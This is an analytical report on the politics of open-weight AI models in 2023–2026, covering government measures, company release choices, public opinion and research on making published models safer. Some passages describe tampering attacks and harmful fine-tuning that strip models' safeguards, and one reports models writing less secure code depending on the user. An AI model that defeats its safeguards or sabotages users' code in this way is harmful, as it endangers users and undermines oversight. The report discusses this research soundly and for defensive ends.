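By late 2026, none of the United States, the European Union or China was known to have imposed a general ban on publishing the weights of powerful models, so these cases can't show what leads to one. They can help explain why governments adopted some smaller measures and dropped others, and why companies published some models and kept others closed. Government and company decisions need to be considered separately because a company can change its release policy quickly without persuading anyone else.

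### Government decisions

In the table below, "substitute" means that people who lost a model could switch to a comparable one. "Enforceable" means that the government could make the measure work in practice. The entries are judgements, and those on industry and substitutes are the most debatable.

| Decision | Outcome | Preceding shock | Change in office | Industry | Substitute | Foreign models | Enforceable |
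|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act deal, December 2023 | Duties, with a partial exemption for open models | ChatGPT | No | Divided | Yes | Mostly | Before release |
| NTIA report, July 2024 | No limits | LLaMA leak | No | Mostly against limits | Partly | No | Before release |
| SB 1047, September 2024 | Vetoed | No new one | No | Mostly against | Yes | No | Before release |
| Export rule, January 2025 | Limits on closed weights only | No new one | Not yet | Unclear | Yes | No | For closed weights |
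| Withdrawal of that rule, May 2025 | Limits ended | DeepSeek R1 | New president | Unclear | – | No | – |
| Four measures on Chinese models, 2025 | Dropped | DeepSeek R1 | New president | Unclear | Partly | Yes | Partly |
| SB 53, September 2025 | Disclosure duties | DeepSeek R1 | No | Divided | Yes | No | Yes |
| Export controls on Anthropic, June 2026 | Imposed | Mythos | Advisers leaving | Unclear | Yes | No | Yes |
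| Review framework, August 2026 | Open models exempt | Kimi K3 | Advisers gone | Mostly against limits | Few | Mostly | Before release |
| Distillation advisory, September 2026 | Issued | Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 | Advisers gone | Open to narrow action | Not needed | Yes | Voluntary |
| DeepSeek ban in civilian agencies, October 2026 | Imposed | South Korean bank attacks | Advisers gone | Unclear | Yes | Yes | Yes |

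Shocks alone predicted little about release policy. The release of Kimi K3 preceded both the August exemption for open models and the September advisory against Chinese labs. A change of president ended the January 2025 export rule within four months, but neither administration restricted published weights. Foreign origin made officials more likely to threaten a model, but they dropped all four measures against Chinese models in 2025, and the harshest action of 2026 targeted an American company.

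Enforceability was a better predictor of changes in release policy. A senior official told Fox Business that Anthropic's "recklessness" in handling concerns about Fable 5 had led to the June controls (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). The government could act on that complaint because Anthropic could take its models offline. Developers can't withdraw weights that people have already downloaded, and Tom's Hardware described an outright American ban on Chinese open models as nearly impossible. The October ban on DeepSeek in government systems was practical because agencies control their own computers. It covered third-party products developed using DeepSeek as well as the company's own, according to the Associated Press (2026, *China Defends DeepSeek After US Ban of Its AI From Government Systems*).

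SB 1047 is the main exception, because the governor vetoed it even though California could have enforced much of it against American developers before release. A better rule is that measures failed when they would have stopped private Americans from publishing or using open weights, and had a good chance of adoption otherwise. SB 53, the controls on Anthropic, the advisory and the agency ban all fit this rule. The rule is partly circular, because legislators and officials trim proposals until they can pass. Even so, the content of a measure seems to have mattered more than the event before it.

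The availability of substitutes is hard to judge because it depends on price. According to *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026), the companies that the House committees investigated were using Chinese models for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory. American models can do those jobs too, but they often cost more.

### The advisory dropped in 2025 and issued in 2026

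The closest comparison is between a security advisory on Chinese labs that officials considered and dropped in 2025 and one they issued on September 8, 2026, under the same president. But the two had different purposes. The 2025 version would in practice have discouraged American companies from using Chinese models, a source told Axios. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) advises American developers whose models Chinese labs were allegedly copying. Its three main recommendations are to detect suspicious use, subtly alter the answers that suspected copiers receive, and share information with other companies. None of them involves customers avoiding Chinese models.

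| | Considered in 2025 | Issued in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Main audience | Companies that might use Chinese models | Companies whose models were being copied |
| Agencies | NSA and Office of the National Cyber Director | NSA, CISA and FBI |
| White House advisers | Sacks and Krishnan in their posts | Sacks in a less powerful post, Krishnan gone |
| Chinese models | R1 and its early successors | Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 |
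| Distillation complaints | Mainly OpenAI's, about DeepSeek | Several labs' and the White House's, about many companies |
| Industry's public position | No joint statement | More than 270 signatories, who accepted targeted action on unlawful copying |

Krishnan's departure, the release of Kimi K3 and the White House's accusation against Moonshot all came within about a month, so nobody can separate their effects. They also reinforced one another, because a stronger Chinese model made the complaints about copying more urgent and gave the remaining hawks a better argument.

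K3 cannot have started the change, because the White House had already accused China of "industrial-scale" copying in April, as Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reported. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and its partner opened their investigation the same month. The change of advisers was not enough to explain the shift either, because mostly the same officials had exempted open models from review in August. Unlike a review requirement, the advisory helped closed labs and placed no burden on American publishers or users. A version that discouraged the use of Chinese models might well have failed again.

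New evidence about copying may have helped too, but the advisory's timeline is puzzling. The agencies write that DeepSeek copied GPT-5, among other models, between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. R1 came out in January 2025, and GPT-5 didn't come out until August. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, but they don't say so.

Officials may have chosen an advisory over a harsher measure for diplomatic reasons. In June the government was holding off on adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other companies to the Entity List to avoid tension with Beijing, according to a Reuters report in Malay Mail (2026). The list had not changed since October 2025, its longest pause in over a decade.

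However, the prospect of a summit did not always prevent tough measures. On November 16 the Commerce Department issued rules to stop Chinese companies from using restricted American chips through data centres in other countries. President Trump left that day for Asia, where he expected to meet Xi Jinping (Tang, 2026, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access*). The rules, which took effect immediately, require overseas data centres that serve companies in China and several other countries to identify their users. Officials can check a data centre's customers more easily than they can find every copy of a model file, so enforceability may again have influenced policy.

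### Company decisions

No law forced any of the release decisions below. They followed the way each company made money more closely than they followed government policy.

| Decision | Weights published? | Preceding event | Did the company sell access? | Stronger model kept closed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, Llama 2, 2023 | Yes | LLaMA leak | No | No |
| Mistral, Mistral Large, 2024 | No | EU AI Act deal | Yes | This was its best |
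| OpenAI, gpt-oss, 2025 | Yes | DeepSeek R1 | Yes | Yes |
| Meta, Muse Spark, April 2026 | No | Llama 4's poor reception | Starting to | This was its best |
| Z.ai, GLM-5.3, August 2026 | After two weeks | Kimi K3 | Yes | No |
| Meta, Muse Spark Open, October 2026 | Yes | Kimi K3 | Yes | Yes |
| Moonshot, Kimi K3.1 Pro, November 2026 | Yes | White House accusation | Yes | None known |
| Alibaba, Qwen4-Max, November 2026 | No | White House accusation | Yes | This was its flagship |
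| Amazon, Ergo, December 2026 | Yes | Kimi K3 | Yes, mainly to others' models | Unclear |

A simple prediction is that companies that sell access to their models will keep their best one closed. OpenAI, Alibaba and Meta did so in 2026, as did Mistral in 2024, but Moonshot and Z.ai sell access and still publish their best models. One explanation is that a company with few customers abroad gains more from wide use than it loses in sales. Meinhardt and colleagues' finding that Chinese researchers see publication as a way to gain standing supports this. But adding a condition about foreign customers makes the theory harder to refute, and Alibaba's choice shows that a Chinese company can decide to keep its best model closed.

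The US government's support for open weights had little visible effect on release policy. Meta closed its best model nine months after the White House endorsed open weights. Competitors' models mattered more. Free Chinese models gave OpenAI a reason to release an open-weight model and gave Meta and Amazon a market for an American alternative.

### Where the framework's hypotheses hold and fail

The prediction that alliances stay stable for about a decade fails most clearly for the closed labs. In 2024 startup founders opposed SB 1047 alongside OpenAI and Google, but two years later many startups campaigned against a ban they feared OpenAI and Anthropic wanted. OpenAI and Anthropic had taken different sides on SB 1047. In July 2026 both warned officials about powerful open models, but only OpenAI, of the two, then signed the industry letter.

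Other alliances lasted. Meta, Andreessen Horowitz, Y Combinator, Mozilla, Hugging Face and EleutherAI all defended openness in 2023 or 2024 and signed the letter in 2026. Meta belongs on that list because its lobbying hardly changed when it closed its best model. A steady core seems to remain while other companies join or leave as the question changes. Ingold and colleagues expected short-lived coalitions in a young subsystem, which partly excuses the failure. But three years is too short to confirm the hypothesis even for the core, and a letter in favour of openness doesn't show which former supporters declined to sign.

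Purposive groups such as MIRI and the Open Source Initiative changed their positions less than companies did, as the framework predicts. This hypothesis has the best support, but economic interest predicts the same pattern for companies, and the nonprofits gave up little by staying consistent.

The hypothesis that people give up secondary beliefs first is harder to assess. SB 1047's ban on dangerous releases survived the amendments of 2024, but Senator Wiener left it out of SB 53 a year later. This fits the hypothesis if the ban was only a means to an end, but not if it expressed a core belief that the state should be able to stop a release. Wiener may not have changed his mind, since legislators often settle for what a governor will sign.

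Government agencies were not always more moderate than their interest-group allies. In 2024, NTIA was more moderate than the safety groups, rejecting the limits they wanted but keeping the option of imposing them later. In 2026, American officials seemed less moderate than Anthropic. They discussed a blacklist and a ban on cloud companies' dealings with Chinese developers, while Anthropic publicly opposed banning open weights. This exception is uncertain because Anthropic may have asked for stronger measures in private.

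The hypothesis about major change can hardly fail here, because the framework allows for so many causes that at least one preceded nearly every decision, including the decisions to do nothing. The EU's first duties for general-purpose models fit the hypothesis, since they followed both a shock and a negotiated agreement. The related claim, that a programme's core survives while its makers hold power, fits the withdrawal of Biden's export rule but doesn't explain why the exemption for published weights outlived his administration. The only good example of learning between opponents is the Carnegie discussions of 2024, which did not decide any policy.

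### How the rival theories do

Economic interest explains company releases better than the framework does, but government decisions less well. It fits the EU's threshold, which spared European developers at first, and the August exemption, which American publishers wanted. It does not easily explain why Washington put export controls on a leading American lab. The narrower bootleggers-and-Baptists theory did not fit the fight over SB 1047, a bill that safety groups supported and OpenAI and Google opposed. It fits the events of July 2026 better, if the New York Times was right that closed labs had pushed for restrictions on Chinese rivals.

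Multiple streams theory explains timing well, and the November chip rule closely fits it. The House had already passed a bill to control remote access to chips. Then Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive after scrutiny of his ties to a Chinese executive who had led Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting chips to China. The rule appeared within days, and *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) called it the first policy response to the scandal. Officials probably could not have written it from scratch in that time. The theory is less useful for predicting which proposals fail. GLM-5.3 created an opportunity for compulsory safety testing, which Anthropic had already proposed, but Congress did not adopt it.

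Punctuated equilibrium fits American policy on closed models, where years without federal limits on releases ended abruptly in June 2026. For open weights, only the quiet period has occurred so far. Responsibility seems to be moving to security and financial officials, and under the theory, rapid change often starts with such a shift. A communications agency ran the 2024 inquiry, whereas the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the chip rule, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). The theory does not predict when rapid change will come, so a few more quiet years would not refute it.

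### Can language models forecast this kind of politics?

A larger set of cases could reduce the dependence on one analyst's judgement. *GPS-BENCH* (Le, Bui and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,233 AI laws, rules and policies and tested how well language models could predict whether each measure passed, which of 34 kinds of organisation it affected, and whether each kind gained or lost. The models also simulated organisations' policy positions and coalitions, but the main scores do not measure whether these simulations were right.

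For the tests, the researchers separated pre-2024 policies from later ones and used labels from official records or human annotators. They scored forecasts of whether a measure would pass by balanced accuracy, which averages the success rates on measures that passed and measures that failed. Random guessing would score 0.5.

| Information used | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| The bill alone | 0.80 |
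| The jurisdiction alone, without a language model | 0.86 |
| The bill and earlier events | 0.89 |

Knowing where a measure was proposed was more useful for prediction than having a language model read it. Adding earlier events improved the predictions, which fits theories that emphasise timing, but the final lead over the simple baseline was only three points.

Forecasts of who would gain or lose were more accurate when one model considered all the organisations together than when separate agents each represented one organisation. The single model scored 0.77 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the agents scored 0.65 at first and 0.70 after three rounds of discussion.

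The result on US–China alliances comes from a simulation of the 2022 American controls on advanced chips. Thirteen agents representing governments, chip companies, AI labs and others formed 77 coalitions, none of which included both American and Chinese participants. When the researchers told every agent to include a rival, 37 of 72 coalitions included both. In a separate debate, commercial participants from both countries wanted looser limits, so they shared an interest even though they had not chosen to ally. American startups behaved somewhat similarly in July 2026, when they defended access to Chinese models without any known alliance with the developers.

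This is weak evidence about real alliances. Le and colleagues acknowledge that the result depends on the instructions, and the models they used had learned from text written after 2022. The agents changed their positions during the debate in only 1 of 370 chances with one model and 13 of 390 with another, but some stability was to be expected because the researchers had built them from organisations' past behaviour and objectives. Another simulation paired Anthropic with OpenAI on SB 1047, although the two companies ended up on different sides. The public records behind the agents also leave out most private negotiation, which was important in the fight over Chinese models.

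### Few cases and hindsight

The comparison of actual decisions covers so few cases that several explanations will fit them. The government table has eleven decisions, but its six possible causes would allow 64 combinations even if each were a simple yes or no. The decisions are also not independent, since the fight over SB 1047 shaped SB 53, and the same officials reacted to the same Chinese models in August and September 2026.

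The selection of cases also favours proposals that became public. The only evidence for the four measures dropped in 2025 comes from two anonymous sources, and officials may have abandoned others that nobody described to a reporter. Anyone who judges whether industry was "united" also already knows who won, which could bias the judgement. Two people who did not know the outcomes could code the table separately, but the best protection is to make predictions before the events.

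### Expectations for 2027

Democrats won both chambers of Congress on November 3, 2026, which gives them more power over investigations, spending and legislation (Franzen, 2026, *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*). They plan bills on independent testing of advanced models and on companies' liability for harm, according to *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (Claims Journal, 2026). Trump has repeatedly dismissed calls for mandatory rules, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. Democrats could instead attach rules to bills that Congress must pass every year. Ed Mills, a policy analyst at the financial firm Raymond James, thought legislation was much more likely than people expected.

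The victory's effect on open weights is less clear. Lori Trahan wants independent experts to test leading models, which could burden open-weight publishers if the tests cover models with their safeguards removed. Zoe Lofgren, who is seeking to lead the House Science Committee, opposed SB 1047 partly to protect open models. Democrats are therefore likely to push harder for testing without agreeing on how it should affect published weights.

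The probabilities below are rough judgements as of early December 2026.

| Event | Deadline | Probability | What a surprise would suggest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Congress bans the publication of open-weight models as a category | December 31, 2027 | 2% | Punctuated equilibrium was right about a sudden change |
| A House committee questions a frontier lab's executive in public about AI safety | July 31, 2027 | 90% | Control of committees matters less than expected |
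| Federal law requires independent safety tests of the most capable models | December 31, 2027 | 12% | A crisis or a must-pass bill overcame the president's opposition |
| The Commerce Department newly lists DeepSeek or Moonshot on the Entity List | June 30, 2027 | 30% | Security concerns outweighed diplomacy |
| OpenAI and Meta both keep their most capable public models closed | December 31, 2027 | 90% | Income from access matters less than it seems |
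| At least two of DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai publish new flagship weights | December 31, 2027 | 80% | Beijing imposed limits, or Chinese companies' business plans changed |
| Mozilla, Hugging Face and EleutherAI all still oppose a general licensing rule for open weights | December 31, 2027 | 95% | Even the stable core of the open coalition can break |

The forecast about Chinese releases is less certain because Beijing was reportedly considering export restrictions that would cover open weights, as *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) noted in July. If several companies stop flagship releases at about the same time, that would be better evidence of a government order than one company's decision to charge for its best model.

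Le and colleagues plan an earlier test of the language-model forecasts. They recorded 68 predictions about pending measures, to be scored after the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027.

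## Where safety arguments gained and lost ground

People who call open-weight models unsafe may be worried about biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of human control, or hidden behaviour in foreign models. Supporters of openness also make a safety argument, that a few closed labs could gain too much power. These arguments come from different people and have persuaded different audiences.

| Argument | Main advocates | Who accepted it | What followed for open weights |
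|---|---|---|---|
| Biological misuse | Closed labs, biosecurity researchers | Mostly the labs themselves | Data filtering and tests at OpenAI; no known limit on publication |
| Cyberattack | Closed labs, government testers | Security agencies, House committees, some Chinese developers | A two-week delay for GLM-5.3 and weaker hacking skills in Kimi K3.1 Pro; no American limit |
| Loss of control | MIRI, Yoshua Bengio, Dario Amodei | Most voters in one poll, some lab employees | No known rule |
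| Hidden behaviour in foreign models | China hawks, some think tanks | House committees | Proposals to disclose which models a product contains; perhaps the DeepSeek ban in civilian agencies |
| Concentration of power | Mozilla, Mistral, Nvidia, startups | The Trump White House | Support in the 2025 Action Plan; exemption from federal review |

Biological misuse has worried closed labs more than it has influenced governments. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes warnings from three labs that year. Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 would significantly help people with basic scientific training to make biological weapons. As a precaution, OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent as highly capable in biology, and Google DeepMind thought a model might reach the company's danger threshold within months. In Washington, NTIA found in 2024 that models gave no more help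 than the internet, and the classified test that President Trump ordered in 2026 concerns hacking.

Warnings about cyberattacks reached a wider audience, including Chinese developers. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) connects Moonshot's decision to growing fears that autonomous AI could make hacking much worse.

Concern about loss of control has led to action mainly inside closed labs. In September 2026 Amodei called on the industry to slow the development of its most powerful models, according to Koopman's *Anthropic boss warns AI could 'outrun our ability' to control it* (2026). On November 30 he announced that Anthropic would delay training its next model by at least six weeks. After training a model that advances the frontier, the company will also try waiting 14 days before using it for research on improving later models. A developer can enforce such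 a wait only while it controls the weights, because any other lab could start using the model as soon as the weights were published.

The evidence of hidden behaviour is mixed with evidence of other problems. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, from October 2026, cites independent tests in which Chinese models were far easier to hijack than American ones, which is evidence of weak safeguards rather than hidden behaviour. It also reports that several of the models wrote less secure code depending on who the user was. That is closer to what people fear, but it does not establish that anyone intended it. The DeepSeek ban came after attackers had used a DeepSeek model against South Korean banks, so suspicion of hidden behaviour was at most one of its causes.

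Advocates of openness present concentration of power as a safety problem as well as an economic one. In the July letter, NVIDIA and the other signatories argued that closed models can be breached and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. When journalists asked Mistral about a critical report on AI companies' safety practices, it said that "a handful of companies deciding, behind closed doors, what's safe" was itself a risk, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). On American policy towards weights specifically, this argument has had the most success, though it also had the richest supporters.

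### Measured dangers and general warnings

Officials and developers have responded more to warnings about hacking than to warnings about loss of control. One likely reason is that testers can measure a model's hacking ability. For example, American, Japanese and private testers could check GLM-5.3's scores.

But a danger can be well measured and still not lead to restrictions. Hacking was already the best-measured danger in August 2026, when officials exempted open models from review. Measurements can also support release, as when OpenAI tested gpt-oss for biological and hacking risks and used the results to help justify publishing it. The White House also did not need a benchmark to worry about a few labs dominating AI. Measured evidence seems to matter most to people who test models or decide when to release them, and there is less sign that it moves politicians who already have a view.

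### Arguments about China

In the autumn of 2026, the US government banned DeepSeek from civilian agencies and issued an advisory about Chinese copying, but Anthropic's proposal to test every highly capable model did not become law. This suggests that arguments about China succeed where arguments that don't single out a country fail.

Mentioning China may help to pass narrow measures against Chinese companies, but officials dropped four measures against Chinese models in 2025. Their harshest action in 2026 was against Anthropic, an American company, and SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act apply to developers of any nationality. Rivalry with China also does not settle whether Americans should publish weights, because people use it to argue for publication too.

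Hedlin argues that capable American open-weight models could help the United States and China cooperate on safety. If the United States proposed common safety limits for open-weight models without having any capable ones of its own, he writes, China could see the proposal as an attempt to cripple its industry. If both countries had strong open models, each would be giving up something comparable.

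### Warnings from companies that sell closed models

Critics often dismiss the closed labs' warnings as self-interest. The technology analyst Ben Thompson argued more subtly that Anthropic's sincere belief in its own commitment to safety gives it licence to favour its own business aggressively (Thompson, 2026, *Anthropic's Safety Superpower*). Stan (2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO*) pointed out that both labs called for a global slowdown, released new flagship models and filed for stock-market listings within the same fortnight in June.

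The suspicion persisted even after Anthropic announced its costly six-week delay. The Chinese technology site InfoQ quoted one commenter who thought both labs wanted to become federally protected monopolies before they had to compete with Google, open source or China. An anonymous comment can't show how common this opinion is.

The Financial Times analysed official statements, social media posts and articles from Anthropic, OpenAI and their chief executives to gauge how much each lab warns. In 2026, five of every 1,000 words from Anthropic concerned risk, regulation or restrictions, compared with 0.6 from OpenAI, as Ars Technica's *How Anthropic may have talked itself into an AI export ban* (2026) reports.

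The count has several limits as evidence that audiences discount such warnings:

- It covers what the companies said, not how anyone reacted.
- It combines risk with regulation and restrictions, so a complaint about a rule may count the same as a warning of catastrophe.
- Anthropic was in a public dispute with the government that year, which gave it more reason to mention restrictions.
- Critics accuse OpenAI of self-interest too, although it used such language far less.

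But the count attracted attention because some technologists blamed Anthropic's warnings for the June export controls on its own models. If they were right, officials took the warnings seriously, at great cost to the company. Axios' *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry* (2026) explained that the valuations of Anthropic and OpenAI depend on selling their best models worldwide. A company that wanted only to make money would be unlikely to invite such controls, though Anthropic may not have foreseen them.

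The digital rights group EFF agreed that Anthropic had fed public anxiety about its models, but it considered the official security concerns a pretext. It saw the controls as another step in a campaign against Anthropic for refusing to let the Pentagon use its models for fully autonomous weapons or domestic spying. If EFF is right, the controls are weak evidence that officials believed the warnings.

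GLM-5.3 is a clearer counterexample. The House committees relied on Anthropic's test of a competitor's model after a government body had already reached a similar judgement. Politicians appear willing to use evidence from a company with a stake in the outcome, at least when a neutral tester agrees with it or it supports what they already want.

### What the public thinks

Most Americans want more regulation of AI. In a June and July 2026 survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, 68% said the government had done too little to regulate it and 8% said too much. *AI Toplines* (2026), a June poll of 1,007 likely voters by the pro-regulation Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, found that 65% wanted compulsory government review of the most advanced models before release and 22% preferred voluntary review. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*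 found in April that a majority of voters would choose stricter rules even if the United States might lose its lead over China.

These answers don't show what people think about open weights, because someone can want the government to test every powerful model and also want developers to publish the ones that pass. In AIPI's poll, 84% agreed with a statement that there is a serious risk of losing control of AI and that Congress should ensure somebody addresses it, but the statement was easy to accept because it combined two claims and included no counterargument.

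At least one poll asked directly about publication. AIPI's *Poll Shows Voters Oppose Open Sourcing AI Models* reported that 47% opposed open-sourcing powerful models and 23% supported it, leaving about three in ten on neither side. YouGov conducted the poll, evidently in September 2023, before DeepSeek R1 or any federal inquiry into open weights. Few respondents can have known what open-sourcing a model involves, and the sponsor had a position on the subject. The result is a reason to doubt that the public supports open weights, but a poor guide to opinion in 2026.

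### Can technical work narrow the dispute?

The two sides would have much less to argue about if developers could publish a useful model that could not be made dangerous. Researchers have tried to remove dangerous knowledge before training, to make safeguards harder to undo, and to confine dangerous skills to a removable part of the model.

The first approach has the best results so far. O'Brien and Casper's team, from EleutherAI and Britain's AI Security Institute, trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch after removing documents related to biological threats. Their stricter filter discarded any document containing at least two terms from a list, or 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of training. In a less strict version, a small AI classifier rechecked suspicious documents from the final stage. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

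The filtered models did poorly on questions about dangerous biology but showed no loss of unrelated abilities. They resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of the missing material, more than ten times as much as earlier defences had withstood. But the models could still use dangerous information when a user supplied it, and no defence or combination of defences the team tested withstood every attack. The models were small, and the questions tested knowledge related to biological threats, not the ability to carry out an attack.

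O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps is not much computing for a determined attacker. They suggest that good data may be the real obstacle. The harmless data they used in place of dangerous biology, along with its test questions, had cost its makers more than $200,000 to prepare. Nobody has yet measured how much of a barrier the need for such data would be in practice.

OpenAI had less success with filtering. For gpt-oss, it reused an existing filter for hazardous material and roughly halved several biology datasets. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been cut in this way. The two models did about equally well on biology, so the reduction had brought no "easy wins". The studies do not flatly contradict each other,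 because halving some of the data is different from removing nearly all of it.

Filtering may also work better against some dangers than others. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* concludes that it works better for whole fields of science than for general tendencies such as toxicity, and that nobody knows whether it can separate knowledge of attacking computers from knowledge of defending them. Constantin (2026) reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the model was still much better at hacking than its predecessor after Moonshot had cut hacking data, which gives some reason to doubt that it can. Filtering therefore looks most promising for biology, but the sharpest disputes of 2026 were about hacking.

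Attempts to make safeguards permanent after the main training have mostly failed. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models, five of which had special defences, against nine kinds of tampering. It scored harmful answers from 0 to 1 and counted only attacks that lowered a model's score on a general knowledge test by no more than 10%. Every model reached at least 0.74 under the most effective attack. Most of the models were small, and the study measured willingness to answer, not whether the answers would work. Developers often report that a defence survives thousands of steps of harmful training, but outside testers have overcome the best ones within several hundred, according to *Open Technical Problems*.

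The third approach is modular training. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, add small modules to a model and steer what it learns about a sensitive subject into one of them. The developer can then remove the virology module, for instance, and keep the rest. They score each version on each subject like this:

score = training an ordinary model needs to do equally well ÷ the ordinary model's full training

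A score of 1 means no loss, and 0 would mean no knowledge of the subject. In a first experiment with children's stories, the modular model averaged 0.95 on the subjects it was meant to keep. On one removed subject it scored 0.61, close to the 0.65 of a model trained without those stories. Neither score is near zero, probably because children's stories have so much in common.

Roland and colleagues tested the method on virology, cybersecurity and nuclear physics. Removing a module worked about as well as filtering the training data, and it held up better against retraining than trying to erase the knowledge after training. One modular model could also replace five separately filtered ones, at a fifth of the training cost. However, the simulated attacker had only about half a million tokens of data, and the largest model tested had 5 billion parameters. Kimi K3.1 Pro, in the 3-trillion-parameter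 class, is about 600 times as large.

A developer could publish such a model without its virology module and give the full version to approved laboratories. *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* (2026) objects that withholding parameters undermines the purpose of an open-weight release. That is true for a virologist who wants to work independently, but a company that wants a cheap private model for answering customers' questions would lose very little.

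### Testing for the worst case

Even if safeguards can fail, a developer can test how dangerous a model would be without them. OpenAI did this before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025. Its researchers trained the larger model to stop refusing requests and to perform as well as possible in biology and hacking. They assumed an attacker with technical expertise and at least a million dollars to spend on computing.

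The altered model beat o3, a closed OpenAI model, by one point on one of the company's biology tests but did worse than o3 on the others and in hacking. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" danger level. In outside biology tests by the nonprofit SecureBio, the altered model did about as well as o3 on average and three to five points better than DeepSeek R1. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add slightly to the biological abilities of open models. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), an internal safety group reviewed the work and agreed that the model had not reached the High level.

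The researchers did not give the other open models the same harmful training as gpt-oss, which probably made gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison than it was. Other weaknesses suggest too much confidence in its safety. OpenAI set the threshold, ran most of the tests and made the release decision, and it did not try to maximise the model's ability to improve AI systems. Attackers may also find better training methods later, when nobody can withdraw the weights.

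Even so, this test was much harder than checking whether the published version refuses bad requests. When *Open Technical Problems* appeared in August 2026, gpt-oss was the only frontier open-weight model known to have had such a test reported before release.

Technical work has already brought some opponents together. EleutherAI, which signed the July letter, studied filtering with a government security institute. *Open Technical Problems* lists Rishi Bommasani, who helped write the marginal-risk paper, as a co-author alongside a Hugging Face researcher and Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, whose sister organisation sponsored SB 1047. They agree on which problems need solving, but they did not have to agree on what developers should do until those problems are solved. Experiments with weights also cannot show how much power a few companies should have.

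### Tiers and a safe harbour

In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) propose that developers publish a model only when tests give credible evidence that people can manage its risks, and share riskier models in more limited ways. They point out that one company can now publish, with minimal evaluation, a model that another would consider too dangerous.

This would let most releases continue, and it resembles what OpenAI and Meta already do when they publish a weaker model and keep the best one closed. The TamperBench results suggest that testers should grade a model on what it can do without its safeguards. On that basis, GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 might belong in different tiers, although Z.ai built both from the same base model.

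The plan would not end the argument over the burden of proof, because it would require developers to supply evidence of safety before publishing, while supporters of the marginal-risk test put that burden on people who want limits. Tiers would also work badly if only some countries used them. Once a foreign lab had published an equally capable model, keeping the American one closed would protect almost nobody, and its developer would lose users.

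The leading closed labs want Congress to protect them from antitrust liability when they cooperate against security threats and Chinese distillation. The Manhattan Institute proposes that labs using this protection be required to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after each model passes an independent risk evaluation. Startups would then know when to expect the next American open-weight model.

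People could accept this proposal without changing their core beliefs, which makes it more practical than most attempts at compromise. It also addresses the fear of concentrated power, although letting the largest labs cooperate more closely could make that problem worse. A lab might refuse if it expected to lose more in sales to its own free model than the protection was worth. A lab that accepted could satisfy a loosely written duty by releasing a model too weak to threaten its business, so the terms would have to specify how far behind the lab's best model a release could be.
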